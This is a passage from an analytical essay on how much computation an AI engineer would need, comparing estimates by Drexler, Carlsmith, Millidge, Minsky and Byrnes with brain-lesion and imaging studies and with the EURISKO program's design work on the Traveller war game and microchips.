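The computing costs in Drexler's table are fairly solid, but nobody has measured the brain fractions. Any error in the fraction carries straight through to the answer, as it does here for speech:

| Fraction of the brain that does the recogniser's job | Implied capacity of the whole brain (FLOP/s) | Ratio |
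|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10¹¹ | 10,000 |
| 1/1,000 (Drexler's assumption) | 10¹² | 1,000 |
| 1/10,000 | 10¹³ | 100 |
| 1/100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1 |

Drexler acknowledged that the share of the brain used for the early stages of vision is uncertain, but he thought it would be difficult to argue that it is more than a tenth or less than a thousandth. Even a thousandth gives a ratio of 100 for photographs.

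Carlsmith based his visual cortex estimate on the same figure for photographs, about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Drexler's assumed fraction scales that to 10¹³ for the whole brain, while Carlsmith arrived at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, which eliminates Drexler's hundredfold advantage. The estimates differ only because Drexler and Carlsmith guessed differently about how much of the brain does this work and how much of the work the machine does not do.

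There is some evidence that machines are much worse than people at following speech in difficult conditions. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) compared people with a modern speech recogniser on deliberately difficult recordings. When voices came from varying positions, listeners repeated the target sentence correctly 92% of the time on average, while the recogniser's transcripts of overlapping voices were largely unintelligible. With background noise as loud as the speech, people caught 80% of the key words, using the meaning of the sentence to fill the gaps. The recogniser's error rate in heavy noise was above 80%. These differences are large, although the study had only nine volunteers and took some of its human results from earlier work.

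Other failures are weaker evidence, because they can come from how engineers set up a system. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that speech recognition systems had error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech, but four of them left out 26% to 32% of whispered words. The rest left out at most 3%. One of the four lost words mainly because a separate speech detector discarded them before they reached the recogniser. Relaxing the detector's settings cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%.

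A human listener therefore does more than Deep Speech 2 did, and doing only the system's job may take less than a tenth of the relevant brain areas. If it takes a hundredth, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 100. For the ratio to reach 1, the fraction would have to be a hundred times smaller still, or one ten-thousandth.

Extrapolating from these tasks to engineering is harder to defend. Carlsmith gave functional estimates less weight partly because the brain region being compared may differ from the rest of the brain. Drexler could also use only tasks that machines already did well, which were probably the ones that suited the available methods and hardware. His table therefore omits tasks that no machine could do, which in 2019 included open-ended engineering.

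Drexler's ratios also cover only the compute needed to run a trained system. He put the training of the speech recogniser at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to run the finished program continuously for 300 years. His machine could do that much training in about three hours, and could train the translation system in less than two weeks, whereas people take months to years to learn such skills. He added that one training run can serve any number of copies. But he acknowledged that these methods needed enormous amounts of data and generalised poorly, which would matter a great deal for an engineer facing an unfamiliar problem.

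### Language areas and language models

Millidge made a similar comparison for language, but counted connections instead of operations. He assumed 16 billion neurons in the cortex with 1,000 synapses each, for a total of 16 trillion, and treated each synapse as one parameter of a neural network. Two regions of the cortex, Broca's area and Wernicke's area, are known for their role in language. Millidge estimated that they contain 400 to 700 billion synapses between them. (He put their share of the cortex at about 6%, which would give nearly a trillion, but he thought that share might be a little high.)

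Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, had 540 billion parameters. Millidge concluded that models of about that size, give or take a factor of ten, should be roughly as good at language as people. This fitted his impression that they were much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, such as abstract logic and staying consistent over a long text.

Millidge's figures for the senses look more like Drexler's. He estimated that vision uses about 30% of the cortex, or 3 to 5 trillion synapses, while leading photo classifiers had around 100 million parameters. He put hearing at 700 billion to 1 trillion synapses, while a speech recogniser with nearly human accuracy had 1.2 billion parameters. He thought the brain was either inefficient at these tasks or doing much more than the programs.

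A network like PaLM does about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. To read 250 words a minute, or five to six tokens a second, PaLM would need about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the language areas are 2.5% to 4.4% of the cortex, as Millidge's synapse counts imply, scaling up to the whole cortex gives between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is close to the upper limit implied by Drexler's cautious ratio, and within a factor of ten of Carlsmith's best guess.

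This result depends just as much on the assumed share of the cortex. PaLM could write about physics and law, and a person who does that presumably uses much more than two language areas. If the equivalent work takes a quarter of the cortex, the estimate for the whole cortex falls to about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. On the other hand, neurons may have 10,000 synapses each instead of 1,000. The language areas would then have about ten times as many connections as PaLM had parameters, and Millidge's match in size would disappear.

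### Evolution did not design for computers

Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, use the term "computing overhang" for a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. They think one is likely for AI because evolution produced the human mind without plan or insight, and did not select the brain's algorithms for how well they would run on a computer. It would be a remarkable coincidence if those algorithms were also the most efficient ones for building AI. Following Yudkowsky, they add that deliberate planning evolved recently and that people are poorly adapted to it.

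It is hard to dispute that an algorithm could be more efficient than the brain's, but by how much is unclear. It might be twice as efficient or a million times as efficient. Selection for efficiency was also strong, because the brain uses a lot of energy, and evolution had far longer to refine vision than planning.

That last point implies that if machines need less than brains because evolution is inefficient, the savings should be greatest for the newest abilities. In Millidge's figures, they were instead greatest for vision, which is ancient. The vision programs were tens of thousands of times smaller than the matching brain areas, while the language models were about the same size as theirs. The comparison isn't clean, because the vision programs do much less than a visual system and the language models do more than the two language areas they were matched with. Still, it doesn't support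 the idea that the savings will be especially large for abstract work such as design.

Multiplying the savings from this premise by Drexler's would also be a mistake. His ratios come from programs that already use methods suited to computers, so his low figure for the brain includes whatever was gained by abandoning the brain's methods. Subtracting more for evolution's inefficiency would partly count the same saving twice.

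McCarthy held the most extreme version of this view. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough to be intelligent "if only we knew how to program them". The fastest computers of the late 1970s ran at around 10⁸ FLOP/s, a tenth of what Deep Speech 2 needed for transcription alone and a ten-millionth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

McCarthy argued that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers have failed to understand the mechanisms that would make the task efficient. In chess, for example, programs played at grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions. He expected that a better understanding of how people play would allow programs to play equally well with far less computation.

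McCarthy blamed the "scandalous weakness" of Go programs on programmers' failure to capture how people divide a position into smaller ones and analyse each separately. Researchers have since overcome that weakness by another method. According to Carlsmith, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games against itself. Its developers used computation for training and did not first have to work out how people think about the game. This doesn't refute McCarthy, since a small and elegant Go program may exist, but researchers built a strong one without finding it.

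### How much does an engineer have to know?

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, thought that a mind's knowledge might be surprisingly compact. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace his view to a passage from 1968. Minsky had tried to classify everything a person knows, and found that the categories grew quickly at first but soon became hard to extend. He concluded that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He suggested that unconvinced readers multiply these figures by ten.

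Minsky later raised the estimate. By then, CYC and OpenMind Commonsense, two projects to collect common-sense facts for computers, each had around a million entries. Minsky suspected that each would have to be at least ten times larger to match a not very well-informed person, which suggested 10 to 100 million units of knowledge. At a few hundred bits per unit, he told Freitas and Merkle, the total might be "a few hundred megabytes", so a mind might fit on a 700-megabyte CD.

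Only the low end of Minsky's range fits on the disc. Ten million units of 300 bits each take 375 megabytes, but a hundred million take 3.75 gigabytes, or six discs. Minsky also argued that psychologists had never found people storing more than one or two items a second in long-term memory, which limits them to about 10 million units a year. Over thirty years that allows 300 million units, or about 11 gigabytes, which is still far less than the 10 to 100 terabytes needed to store one bit for each synapse.

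In the 1970s the astronomer Carl Sagan attributed a still lower figure to Minsky, quoting him as saying that a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, might be enough for a true intellect if they were all in the right place. Minsky did not recall saying this and thought the quotation came from the 1968 passage, which counts elements of knowledge rather than bits.

The weak point of Minsky's estimate is that it covers only knowledge someone could write down as separate facts. It isn't clear how many such facts would capture an engineer's sense that a bracket looks too thin. In 2007, McCarthy described CYC as a large but spotty collection, and considered common sense the area in which AI was farthest from human level. Language models later acquired much more general knowledge, but they needed far more storage. At two bytes per parameter, PaLM takes up about a terabyte, roughly three thousand times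 Minsky's 375 megabytes. But PaLM also stores far more facts than any one person knows, so a single engineer's knowledge might take up only a small part of that space.

The amount of memory a system needs is also a poor guide to how much computation it needs. The rules of chess fit on one page, yet Deep Blue needed special chips to play the game well. Drexler mentions networks that contain many specialised parts and activate only the relevant ones for each input, which can raise a network's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation. An AI engineer with a huge store of knowledge could therefore need less computation than one with a tiny store.

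### Enough computation, but no program

Not everyone who expected AI to work differently from the brain expected it to need less computation. In July 1999, Yudkowsky was planning a self-improving AI and did not intend to copy a brain. Another member of a mailing list objected that nobody could say what a human-level AI would require, because nobody had built one. Yudkowsky answered that he had designed one and had to guess at the hardware, since the available hardware is a major factor in how one designs the software. He guessed 10¹⁷ operations per second on ordinary types of processor, but admitted that he might be wrong. His figure is a hundred times Carlsmith's later best guess for a brain.

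If design takes a tenth of the computation that a complete mind does, an AI engineer would need at most about 10¹³ FLOP/s on Drexler's cautious estimate, 10¹⁴ on Carlsmith's best guess and 10¹⁶ on Yudkowsky's. In 2020, a single V100 graphics processor could already supply 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. If either of the lower two figures is right, the hardware to run an AI engineer was on sale that year, and only the software was missing.

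The four premises are reasons to think that a lean program exists, but they don't help anyone write it. McCarthy believed an AI could eventually raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but he said in 2007 that the field had not reached the level where this could begin. He also reported that most researchers thought fundamentally new ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. Looking back in 2006 on the twenty years since his book, Drexler wrote that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas".

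By 2019, Drexler expected broadly capable software to arrive on hardware with substantially more capacity than a brain, because cheap machines probably exceeded the brain already and such software did not yet exist. Vinge had predicted the same thing in 1993, but he believed that brain-level hardware had to come first, whereas Drexler thought that much less might be enough.

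## Does engineering depend on the whole architecture of a mind?

Suppose a hospital asks an engineer to redesign a portable drug pump that keeps failing. She looks at photographs of the cracked cases, reads the nurses' complaints, and remembers a camera that cracked in the same place. She guesses that the nurses are hanging the pump by its tube, although none of them mentioned it, and then decides whether to strengthen the case or add a hook. Calculating stresses is a small part of this job. The rest takes perception, language, memory, common sense and judgment.

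Critics of the lean AI engineer can argue that most real engineering is like this. They only have to show that nobody can tell in advance which mental ability the next design problem will need, not that every problem needs all of them. A machine with no knowledge of nurses would do well until it met a problem in which nurses mattered. An AI that redesigns itself would meet surprises more often than most engineers do, because it would be working on untried designs.

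If the critics are right, the minimum computation needed to do an engineer's job, C(engineering), is about as large as the minimum needed to do everything a brain does, C(functional match).

### The breadth hypothesis

The best-known version of this argument comes from Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, and Edward Feigenbaum, both builders of knowledge-based programs. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) starts from a principle they considered well confirmed, that a program does a complex task well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about that particular task.

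Their evidence included Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 possible structures. The rules of chemical bonding cut that number to about 15 million, and further knowledge of chemistry and one kind of laboratory measurement cut it to about 1 million. Rules for interpreting a second kind of measurement left only one. Speeding up a blind search by the same factor would have required 43 million processors.

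Programs like this were brittle, however. With 50 to 1,000 if-then rules, a program could be competent at a narrow task, but it failed abruptly outside that task. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a program that schedules factory machines. If someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts, but small ones might fall through. The scheduling program can't work this out, because its builders never described the machine in that much detail.

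According to the breadth hypothesis, people facing an unfamiliar problem fall back on more and more general knowledge or draw an analogy with something specific from a distant field. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit might use general electronics, remember other products from the same manufacturer, look for the electrical equivalent of a leaking pipe, turn the device off and on, or hit it. The engineer might also think back to the last few times their car broke down.

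Lenat and Feigenbaum called this a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for their first principle. Some of the evidence came from EURISKO, which ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. They concluded that EURISKO was limited by its lack of the huge stock of everyday knowledge that people share, not by processor time as they had expected. This was their own diagnosis of one program, and they did not test it by giving EURISKO the missing knowledge.

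The hypothesis is about how much a system must know, and Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the amount was manageable. They estimated that fewer than a million "frames", each a structured entry about one concept, would significantly improve performance. One of the estimates behind that number, which they credited to Minsky, assumed that people form four long-term memories an hour, or 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. They expected writing the frames to take about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million.

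They also doubted that faster or more parallel computers would help much with tasks that need a lot of knowledge. They wrote that a million people working on cancer would not find a cure in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine what to try next. So two leading advocates of breadth did not think a shortage of computation was holding AI back.

Broad knowledge could still require a lot of computation if finding the right analogy took a lot of searching. Suppose a system compares a new problem with each of a million entries, and each comparison takes a million FLOP. The whole search takes 10¹² FLOP. A machine running at a thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain could do that in one second. The figure for each comparison is invented, but it would have to be a thousand times higher before a one-second search needed as much computing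 power as Carlsmith's best guess for the brain.

### Many small pieces or a few large insights?

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about how quickly a self-improving AI would progress. In messages that Yudkowsky quoted, Hanson drew three lessons from the history of human progress. First, people try the easy, valuable improvements early, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later. Second, growth is social, because a whole economy improves together rather than one creature alone. Third, large, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from accumulating many small ones. He thought experience with writing AI programs supported the same conclusions.

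Hanson also argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly false, he inferred that the field depended on many little insights that take years to learn. He added that Lenat himself had drawn this lesson from EURISKO and had gone on to collect small pieces of knowledge in CYC.

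Yudkowsky replied that a big insight can be short to write down and slow to understand. He summarised general relativity in two sentences and said that understanding them takes years. He also briefly summarised several AI programs and methods, including neural networks, whose central idea he described as capturing a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He thought Lenat had drawn the wrong lesson from EURISKO, because Lenat had succeeded there with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones in CYC, which had missed all its major goals.

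Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as a few big wins among many useless failures, and expected a self-improving AI to go through sudden breakthroughs separated by bottlenecks. He rejected Hanson's comparison with human history because evolution improved human brains, but those brains did not redesign themselves, as a self-improving AI would. He conceded that some fields, such as voice recognition, had the right principles and improved slowly because they lacked computing power.

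The example of relativity partly supports Hanson. If two sentences are useless to someone without years of physics, the insight depends on a large body of smaller knowledge, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he described science as built mostly of small insights. Language models later gave some support to both men. Their developers relied on a few general methods, including trainable networks, but the models got their breadth from enormous amounts of text. Nobody had to enter the facts by hand, as Lenat did, but training on that text took a great deal of computation. Breadth therefore seems to add more to the computation needed for training than to what a finished system uses for each step.

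### Building an equal and improving without limit

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) distinguished the ability to build an intellectual equal from the ability to keep building better minds. Arguments about self-improvement often combine the two. If people can eventually build an AI that is their intellectual equal, then by assumption that AI could also build its equal. But it doesn't follow that either could keep building better minds without limit. Hall called the level at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality", and he asked whether any mind has reached it.

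He took the arguments against it seriously. Chimpanzees learn many things but will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they try, and people might have a similar limit at a higher level. Programs designed to learn and improve themselves had stalled for half a century. There is also a general reason to expect such limits, which is that any learner needs some built-in bias about which patterns to look for, and a stronger bias makes it learn faster but restricts what it can learn.

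An argument about science as a whole persuaded Hall in the other direction. A single scientist has limited memory, grows old, and may hold on to a mistaken theory for life. The scientific community has no such obvious limit, because different people try different biases and some of those biases fit the world. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited improvement was possible but would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

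The case for the whole mind applies differently to doing an engineer's ordinary work, building an equal, and improving without limit. Each goal is more demanding than the last, and an AI with gaps in its abilities might manage the first but fail at the third. Hall's argument also offers a way around such gaps, since members of a community can make up for one another's weaknesses.

But a community needs more computation than one member. Hall estimated that mature, highly optimised software could run a human equivalent at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and expected early versions to need more. A thousand such researchers working at once would need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, more than Carlsmith's best guess for one brain.

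Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. The coding agents in Anthropic's timeline suggest that he misjudged how soon AI would be able to program. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking jobs by how much of a mind they seem to need.

### What brain damage reveals about general intelligence

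If engineering draws on general intelligence, it matters whether general intelligence depends on the whole brain. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use the term "general intelligence", or g, for what the scores have in common. Researchers can study which parts of the brain g depends on by testing people with lesions, areas of damage caused by strokes, surgery or other events.

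*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of 241 patients. The researchers calculated g from a range of tests, then looked for places in the brain where damage went with lower scores. They found a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and upper back of the brain, along with the white matter that connects distant regions. In a Caltech announcement, Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, said of the possibility that intelligence depends on how the whole brain functions, "that's not what we found."

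A larger study, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), gives a somewhat different map. In 473 patients, it linked g mainly to the left half of the brain and to networks joining the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes. The patients came from a registry at the University of Iowa, whose researchers had also worked on the 2010 study, so the two groups of patients may overlap. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) instead found deficits only after frontal damage, and larger ones when the damage was on the right. Some of the disagreement may arise because fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while g also reflects memory, language and speed.

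Sozer and colleagues describe two patients who scored poorly on visual and spatial tasks for different reasons. One had damage on the right side of the brain and average g, so the problem was specifically spatial. The other had damage on the left side, and low g explained the poor score. An engineer who reads drawings needs both general and spatial ability, and the two depend at least partly on different brain tissue.

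The critics also list language as a necessary ability, and some theorists have considered it the basis of complex thought. *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in 80 patients. The multiple-demand system is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. It lies right beside language regions, so a single lesion can easily damage both.

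To separate the two systems, the researchers mapped how likely each brain location was to belong to each one, using scans of 63 healthy volunteers for the multiple-demand system and 220 for language. They used these maps to weight each patient's damage. They compared each patient's puzzle scores with an estimate of what the patient would have scored before the injury. For comparison, they also tested verbal fluency by asking patients to list words beginning with a given letter.

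| Where the damage was | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand system | −0.304 | 0.171 |
| Language system | 0.043 | −0.275 |

A negative number means more damage went with worse performance. Damage to the multiple-demand system predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage to the language system did not. The method could detect effects of language-system damage, since that damage predicted poorer verbal fluency.

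These correlations are modest. Squaring −0.304 gives about 0.09, so the measure of damage accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence the patients lost. Woolgar and colleagues excluded people with obvious aphasia (loss of language), so their sample lacked the patients with the worst language problems. They also noted that other parts of the brain might contribute, and that language may help people develop abilities that no longer depend on it in adulthood. Their puzzles used shapes and sets of letters, so someone could solve them and still struggle as an engineer because they could not read a specification.

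Lesion studies can show that losing a region harms an ability, but not how much computation the region does. White matter, for example, consists largely of fibres that carry signals from place to place, so cutting it can be disastrous even though little of the processing happens there. The tests are also short, and none requires a patient to design anything.

### Programmers in the scanner

Brain imaging comes closer to engineering, because researchers can scan people while they read code. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) asked 24 people to predict the output of short programs in the programming language Python. Another 19 adults did the same with ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. The scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of how active each brain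 region is.

Reading a program involves both understanding the code and doing whatever the code describes, such as adding three numbers. To separate the two, the researchers also described the same problems in ordinary sentences. If a brain region responded more to the code than to the matching sentences, they attributed the difference to understanding code.

The multiple-demand system responded strongly to both programming languages. For Python, 17 of its 20 regions responded more to code than to sentences. The language system responded more to the sentences, and it responded no more strongly to ScratchJr than to nonsense words. Replacing English variable names with Japanese ones did not detectably change the language system's response, even in people who knew no Japanese. Ivanova and colleagues found no region of the multiple-demand system that specialised in code, and no consistent sign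 of code-reading regions elsewhere, apart from visual areas that probably reacted to ScratchJr's colourful pictures.

Liu and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, a study of 15 programmers with at least five years' experience. Reading code activated a frontal and parietal network that was distinct from the language network. It overlapped with the network for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, with the one for mathematics.

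These results partly support the critics. Programmers use the same flexible system that people use for logic and unfamiliar puzzles, and the brain doesn't seem to have a small, separate programming module that someone could copy on its own. But the flexible system is only part of the brain, so the results don't support the stronger claim that programming takes a whole mind.

The fMRI scans also can't show what fraction of the brain a programmer uses. The method subtracts activity in one condition from activity in another, so a region equally active for code and sentences wouldn't show up. Nor does blood oxygen show how many operations the brain performs. The volunteers also only read short snippets of code. Ivanova and colleagues warned that writing, editing and debugging code, or understanding a large program, might involve more of the brain or different parts of it.

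### Brain size, neuron counts and wiring

People with bigger brains do only slightly better on tests, though they might be expected to do much better if intelligence depended closely on the brain's total computation. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (2026), a study of nearly 39,000 people in three groups, looked for links between general cognitive function and the fibres connecting brain regions. The strongest associations approached 0.3, comparable to the association with brain size. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the differences between people in cognitive function.

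Connections that carry activity during tasks are no better at predicting intelligence. *Choosing explanation over performance* (2024) used the pattern of activity across the whole brain to predict the test scores of 610 people. The predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.31 for general intelligence, 0.27 for crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge) and 0.20 for fluid intelligence.

Hall compared Neanderthals with modern humans. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He inferred that modern humans had a more general ability to learn. The example suggests that a brain's organisation can matter more than its size, though the archaeological record is an imperfect test of intelligence.

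None of this rules out a minimum size. Most healthy adult brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two, so we learn very little from comparing them about a system with a hundredth of a brain's computation. Studies of individual differences also miss whatever everyone has in common. If every engineer needed a working visual cortex and every volunteer had one, it might not explain why some people scored higher than others.

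Neuron counts are a poor guide to computation too, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and have few connections each. Leaving out the cerebellum might do some harm, however. Sozer and colleagues separated visual and spatial ability from g and linked it to a network that includes the left cerebellum, so the cerebellum may give an engineer some help in imagining how parts fit together.

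### Needing every part is not needing every operation

The neuroscience suggests that engineering uses a broad but limited set of brain systems. But even if engineering needed every brain system, including those for perception, language, memory and social understanding, as well as the cerebellum, an AI engineer might not need as much computation as a brain. A machine might do the work of each system more efficiently.

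In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, says he thinks it would be wasteful to simulate neurons in order to run the brain's algorithms. He compares this to a laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and having the simulated calculator do the multiplication. The laptop would get the right answer, but with vastly more work than multiplying the numbers directly, which takes nanoseconds.

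His example from biology is a loop of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. A programmer who knows what the loop does can replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. How much computation this saves depends on how detailed the simulation was. At Carlsmith's 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the 30 neurons takes between 3,000 and 30 million FLOP/s. Calculating a sine 100 times a second, at perhaps 20 FLOP each time, takes 2,000 FLOP/s. That is about 15,000 times less than the most detailed simulation, but only about a third less than the simplest one.

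The computing power a complete system needs can also vary greatly with how closely it copies the original. Byrnes has pointed to software that lets ordinary computers play games written for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect copy of the console struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less exact versions had run the same complete games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs, with about 1/120 of that PC's processor speed.

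Byrnes has applied this reasoning to a system that could invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which surely includes engineering. He began with Carlsmith's calculation but used only the lower synapse count, because the neurons with thousands of synapses each are not typical of the whole brain. He also allowed one FLOP per spike, since he thinks the useful work at a synapse may amount to little more than simple logic:

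10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

He thought that running the brain's algorithms directly, without simulating neurons, might reduce this by another factor of 100, though he did not justify that number. He therefore considered 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card from the early 2020s, can do about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

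Critics objected that such a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on dense grids of numbers, where every entry takes part in the calculation. The brain's wiring is sparse, because each neuron connects to only a few of its neighbors. To run that wiring on the card, a program might have to fill the gaps with zeros and process those too. One critic estimated that this would require updating 10¹⁵ entries 100 times a second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's limit.

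Memory could be an even tighter constraint. If each operation needs a fresh byte of data, 10¹⁴ operations per second require reading 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The card can read only about 10¹², so the work would take about 100 cards. Another objection is that synapses change through complicated chemical processes during learning. A critic who allowed 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second for these processes also arrived at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but he would have given a much lower figure for a brain that only used what it had already learned.

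Byrnes replied that software needn't store information the way the brain does. Each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn for itself how to detect edges, whereas an image-recognition program can learn one edge detector and reuse it everywhere. By comparing the brain's knowledge with what language models store, he first estimated that an adult brain holds about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read 100 times a second. He later allowed for 100 gigabytes. The card could read that much only 10 times a second, and its 24 gigabytes of memory are too little to hold it all.

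His comparison with language models assumes that a language model of 2022 already contained what a person needs for human-level language, which is part of the dispute. The critics also have a point that, although reusing one edge detector saves storage, many processors working in parallel may each need their own copy.

Still, most of the critics' large numbers are estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's connections on hardware that doesn't suit them. They are good reasons to doubt that someone could run a copy of the brain's wiring on a gaming card, but much weaker reasons to think that every system with the same abilities needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because another system might organise its knowledge differently. The objection about learning is harder to dismiss, because engineers keep learning as they work.

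Byrnes's limit also depends on software that nobody has. He was confident that reaching von Neumann's level would take important new ideas. He asked how much hardware a human-level system would need about three years after people widely knew how to build one, when programmers would have made it more efficient. The first working system could therefore need much more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, even if he is right about later ones.

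## What did earlier design programs achieve with little computation?

Estimates such as Byrnes's are about hypothetical software. Real programs have designed things, some on computers far less powerful than any estimate of the brain's computing power, so their record is a more direct test. If a weak computer produced a design worthy of a skilled person, that design didn't require brain-scale hardware.

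The main examples from before language models are Lenat's EURISKO, which ran in the early 1980s, and genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza developed from the late 1980s.

### Rules that could rewrite rules

EURISKO applied heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try a more general version of it". According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored each heuristic as a record with named slots for its conditions, its actions, its usual running time, and its "worth" on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Records for ships, weapons and numbers had the same form, so a rule that could change those records could also change other rules, or itself.

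The program kept lists of tasks, each with reasons for doing it. It picked the task with the strongest reasons, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant, and recorded what they produced and how long they took.

In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons (1982) give an example of a rule applied to itself. Under the rule, their program EURISKO should try more specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just wastes time. The rule itself fit that description, so EURISKO applied it to itself and got several new rules, including a useful one to try extremely specialised versions of anything that usually wastes time.

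Many of EURISKO's changes were bad, but the program could learn from some of them. It once replaced "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, which made the rule look relevant more often without making it more useful. It deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in conditions, became permanent.

### The Traveller fleets

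Traveller is a science fiction war game. In its national tournament, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Players chose about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, engines and weapons, and the rules were more than a hundred pages long. The battles took little tactical skill, so the better design usually won.

Lenat had never played the game. He typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to the fleet that the game's designers had calculated was best. EURISKO then varied the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and looked for differences that might explain which version won. It turned these differences into candidate rules, checked them against earlier battles, and used the rules that fit those battles to guide further changes. One general rule it found was to choose values that are almost,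 but not quite, extreme. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles.

The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle EURISKO lost about 50 ships but destroyed the whole enemy fleet. It won the 1981 tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. They told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

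EURISKO won partly by finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that few of its discoveries would apply to real ships. He thought its lack of common sense had helped, because human players followed habits from real warfare. This fits the breadth hypothesis, since the rules contained everything a player needed to know.

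Lenat also contributed a lot. He left the program running overnight, and each morning he deleted rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. One morning he noticed that a fleet had lost everything except a small lifeboat that no weapon could hit. EURISKO had not rated this design highly, but Lenat made sure the tournament fleet included one. He credited himself with about 60% of the victory and the program with 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

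By 1982 EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the game, running on a Xerox 1100, a personal computer built for the programming language LISP. Even at a million instructions a second, which is probably an overestimate for that machine, the total is only about 5 × 10¹² instructions. A brain at Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that many operations in about five thousandths of a second. But if Lenat spent ten minutes on the results on each of thirty mornings, his brain would have done about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations at the same rate, roughly four million times as many as the computer. The computer's small total therefore doesn't show that the whole job could be done with so little computation.

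### Searching for chip components

EURISKO's work on microchips is better evidence about engineering, because a laboratory could build its designs. In the early 1980s James Gibbons, an electronics professor at Stanford, was making chips with several stacked layers of components, which nobody had much experience designing. Lenat and his colleagues represented a component as a stack of cubes of metal, insulator and different kinds of silicon, and had EURISKO search for useful arrangements.

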